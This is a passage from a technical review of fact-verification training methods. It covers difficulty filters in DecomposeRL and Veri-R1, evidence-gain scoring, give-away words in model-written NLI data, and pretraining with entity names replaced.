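Abbas and colleagues also tried to catch the false citations with NLI models, but these did no better than chance. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen answered from memory in 35 cases, and in none of them did the cited passages contain the answer's value. Yet the NLI model gave those answers a higher average support score than answers that came from the passages.

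These experiments tested question answering rather than fact verification. But Deng and colleagues found that a Llama model given ordinary fine-tuning also kept nearly all its correct verdicts on FEVER after the evidence it cited was removed.

### DecomposeRL keeps examples of middling difficulty

In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters to split a claim into questions, answer them from the evidence and then give a verdict. They used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each claim several times and training favours the attempts that earn an above-average reward. This takes a lot of computation, so they cut the training data to a small set.

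Their difficulty filter uses MiniCheck-7B, an existing verifier that sees both the claim and the evidence. If $p$ is the probability that MiniCheck gives to the correct label, the filter keeps an example when

$$0.3\le p\le0.8.$$

The upper limit removes claims that are easy for MiniCheck. The lower limit is meant to remove mislabelled examples, but it may also remove correctly labelled conflicting examples on which MiniCheck follows a cue.

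| Stage | Claims left |
|---|---|
| Training sets from 14 sources | 155,506 |
| Rules on length, word overlap and named entities | about 76,000 |
| MiniCheck confidence from 0.3 to 0.8 | 24,355 |
| Duplicates, test claims and single-question claims removed | 17,328 |
| Diverse selection, plus 464 claims with long evidence | 5,464 |

The starting total is 115,000 in the abstract but about 155,000 in the body. The counts for the individual sources add up to 155,506, so the abstract's figure is probably an error.

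The body also states that the confidence filter kept 52,000 claims, or 68.1% of the previous stage. The source counts again do not match, with only 24,355 claims remaining. The figures would be consistent if the filter removed 52,000 claims, since removing 68.1% of about 76,350 leaves about 24,355.

The table below gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and refuted claims. The familiar tests are nine datasets that share sources with the training data.

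| Qwen2.5-7B | Nine familiar tests (%) | CoverBench (%) | LLM-AggreFact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted for a verdict only | 83.7 | 52.5 | 74.9 |
| Prompted to reason step by step | 83.3 | 59.7 | 77.2 |
| DecomposeRL | 86.3 | 62.5 | 77.0 |
| Final 5,464 examples chosen at random | 84.8 | 58.2 | 77.4 |
| Labels for only 10% of claims | 84.6 | 60.6 | 78.7 |
| No reward for necessary questions | 86.2 | 53.9 | 76.1 |
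| One pass through the data instead of two | 86.2 | 58.6 | 72.2 |

Roy Dipta and colleagues report 69.8% out-of-domain accuracy, the average of the last two tests, LLM-AggreFact and CoverBench. But LLM-AggreFact isn't out of domain, because it also supplied 1,069 of the 5,464 training examples, more than any other source. Removing training claims that closely matched test claims, as the researchers did, doesn't change that. On CoverBench, the only out-of-domain test of the two, DecomposeRL beats step-by-step prompting by 2.8 points.

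The reward for necessary questions depends on whether removing a question's answer changes the verdict. Dropping this reward lowered the CoverBench score by 8.6 points, more than dropping any of the other four rewards tested this way. Choosing the final examples at random lowered the score by 4.3 points, but it also removed the balancing of labels and sources.

These are single runs, and CoverBench scores vary a lot. The score was 60.6% with labels for a tenth of the claims and 54.3% with labels for half. Roy Dipta and colleagues suggest that the labelled and unlabelled rewards interfere with each other, but the lower score could also be noise.

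All of these ablations keep the confidence filter. Even the random selection draws from the 17,328 claims that passed it, so the experiments don't show whether keeping examples of medium difficulty helped.

### Veri-R1 keeps examples that GPT-4o gets right

*Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o claims from FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER together with sufficient evidence, and kept an example only if GPT-4o chose the correct label and exactly the right pieces of evidence. About 70% of examples passed.

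A filter like Veri-R1's should remove many wrong labels and ambiguous claims, but it also removes correctly labelled examples that GPT-4o finds hard. A model may also fail for reasons unrelated to the example. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* describes a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. A language model correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted the claim, then gave "supported" as its verdict. The filter would discard the example because of that mistake.

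GPT-4o can also give the right label from memory. Requiring it to choose the right evidence doesn't prevent this, since it could recall the fact and then find the sentences that match.

Veri-R1 discourages shortcuts through its reward instead. During training, the model has to search for evidence itself, and its total reward is

$$R=R_{\text{label}}\,w+R_{\text{evidence}}+R_{\text{format}}.$$

A correct label is worth two points, and the other two parts are worth up to one each. For supported and refuted claims, the weight $w$ is 1 if the model finds all the marked evidence, 0.5 if it finds more than half, and 0 otherwise. A model that answers correctly from memory but finds none of the marked evidence therefore earns at most one point, for format, while the same answer with exactly the right evidence earns four.

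The weight is always 1 for "not enough info" (NEI) claims, so a model can earn the full two points for a correct NEI label whatever evidence it cites. He et al. report gains of up to 30 points in joint accuracy, which requires both the label and the evidence to be right. Joint accuracy still can't detect a model that finds the evidence but answers from memory.

### Difficulty and dependence on evidence

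Neither filter tests whether an example can be solved without its evidence. A difficulty filter doesn't distinguish examples that are easy for a verifier because the claim alone reveals the label from those that are easy because the evidence clearly settles the claim.

| | Easy with evidence | Hard with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Easy without evidence | The claim's wording or a known fact gives the label. Both a difficulty filter and a claim-only filter remove it. | The evidence is confusing or incomplete, but the claim gives the label. Only a claim-only filter removes it. |
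| Hard without evidence | The evidence clearly settles the claim. Only a difficulty filter removes it. | The reasoning is hard or the label is wrong. Neither filter removes it, unless the difficulty filter also has a lower limit. |

The bottom-left cell contains the examples where reading the evidence most clearly helps. DecomposeRL's upper limit removes these examples. Veri-R1's filter tends to keep them, but it also keeps those in the top-left cell, from which a model can learn to ignore the evidence.

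Difficulty filters are now common in reinforcement learning. For its image tasks, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) runs the starting model eight times on each problem and keeps the problem if fewer than 80% of the attempts are correct. When every attempt is correct, all receive the same reward for correctness, so that reward provides no training signal. Dropping easy problems therefore saves computation, but it doesn't address shortcuts. A model that guesses at random between two labels is right half the time, so most examples it doesn't understand would pass this filter.

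Someone could instead measure how much the evidence helps. If $c$ is the claim, $e$ the evidence and $y$ the correct label, the gain is

$$g=\log P(y\mid c,e)-\log P(y\mid c).$$

The probabilities below are invented.

| Example | Correct label, claim only | Correct label, claim and evidence | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim gives away the label | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Evidence settles the claim | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
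| Evidence confuses the model | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
| Hard either way | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conflicting example, evidence helps | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.79 |
| Conflicting example, evidence ignored | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

A filter that kept the examples with the largest gains would favour those whose evidence settles the claim, especially against a misleading cue. It would miss the conflicting examples on which the model does not use the evidence, and the model most needs to learn from these. Also keeping examples with a low claim-only probability would reduce this problem.

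No published fact-verification filter appears to use this gap, although related work comes close:

- *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) provides a formal way to measure how much a given kind of model can learn about the label from an input. *Quality over Quantity* (2025) uses a version for single examples to prune NLI training data. It compares the full input with an empty one, so an example with a strong cue in the hypothesis can score as highly as one that requires the premise.
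- *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) compares the probability of a model's answer with and without its context, but uses the difference to find unsupported sentences after training.
- *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) trains a model on the same question with different evidence, so that it learns when it has enough to answer. It doesn't use the differences to select claims.

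Benchmark builders already remove questions that models can answer from memory. *RECON* (2026) gave 1,604 questions to three language models without context and removed the 190 that at least two answered correctly. The same rule would work badly for claims with two labels. If all three models guessed independently, at least two would be right half the time, so the filter would delete about half the dataset. Using probabilities, or requiring correct answers to several reworded versions of a claim, would be safer.

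Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways to detect when a model answers from memory and found that the difference between its predictions with and without the passages worked best. This gap was still too inaccurate to act on, because it reflected what the model knew more than what it used. Even when measured accurately, the gap is small if the model knows a fact and the evidence agrees, whether or not the model reads the evidence. Altering the evidence can distinguish a model that reads it from one that doesn't.

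### Give-away words in model-written data

Language models now write training examples, and these examples contain cues of their own. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the same instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. BERT classifiers given only these hypotheses scored 86% to 96%, compared with 72% on the human-written ones.

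| Writer | A common give-away word | Label | Share with that label (%) | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | sleeping | Contradiction | 84 | 1,747 |
| GPT-4 | swimming | Contradiction | 92 | 16,281 |
| Llama 2 | person | Entailment | 81 | 22,264 |
| Mistral | There | Entailment | 99 | 16,707 |

The four training sets each contain about 134,000 pairs. If a third of GPT-4's pairs are contradictions, roughly a third of those contradictions contain "swimming". Few photographs show people swimming, so "swimming in a pool" is an easy way to contradict almost any caption. Some of Llama's cues came from the instructions, whose example of a neutral hypothesis contained "Someone" and "catch".

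GPT-4's hypotheses were repetitive, but checthe labels would not have revealed this because most of the labels were correct. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI.

The cues also carried over between human-written and model-written hypotheses. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, well above its 72% on SNLI itself. Mixing data from several language models may therefore leave many cues in place.

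These results come from NLI, but a language model that writes false claims for a verifier could produce similar patterns. Quality checks on any such dataset should include a claim-only model. Filtered examples are also easier to replace here than human-written claims, because the generator can produce more, as in Wu and colleagues' work on SNLI.

### Training models to know less

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to prevent models from storing facts. They replaced the names of people, places and other entities in the pretraining text with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each name kept the same placeholder within a document but not across documents, so a model could follow who did what without connecting it to a real person. They left dates and numbers unchanged.

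They trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on the altered text. They then fine-tuned both models on each task, again replacing the names in the second model's inputs. The results below are for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, pretrained on 10 billion tokens.

| Test | Ordinary text | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts without evidence (LAMA), accuracy (%) | 27.3 | 2.1 |
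| FEVER with evidence supplied, F1 (%) | 84.1 | 93.9 |
| FEVER with retrieved evidence, score (%) | 79.6 | 84.2 |
| FEVER with retrieved evidence, abstentions (%) | 13 | 20 |

The model without names recalled almost nothing from memory but did better on FEVER when given evidence. Cohen and colleagues report relative gains of 20% to 25% with retrieved evidence, but those figures hold only for their two question-answering datasets. On FEVER the gain is 4.6 points, a relative gain of about 6%.

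The method removes stored facts but not cues in the claim's wording. In "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers", it replaces the names with placeholders but keeps "did not", which predicts the Refuted label in FEVER, the dataset used to train both models. Some of the improvement could therefore come from relying more on wording once the names carry no information. Placeholders may also make it easier to match a name in the claim with the same name in the evidence. Comparing the two models on claims alone and on FEVER Symmetric would help show which explanation is right.

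The models are also very small by current standards. Pretraining a large model again without names would take far more compute than filtering a verifier's training set, and the resulting model would lack background knowledge that it might need to interpret evidence. Replacing names only during fine-tuning would take less compute. The stored facts would remain in the model's weights, but the model would have fewer chances to predict the correct label by recalling them.
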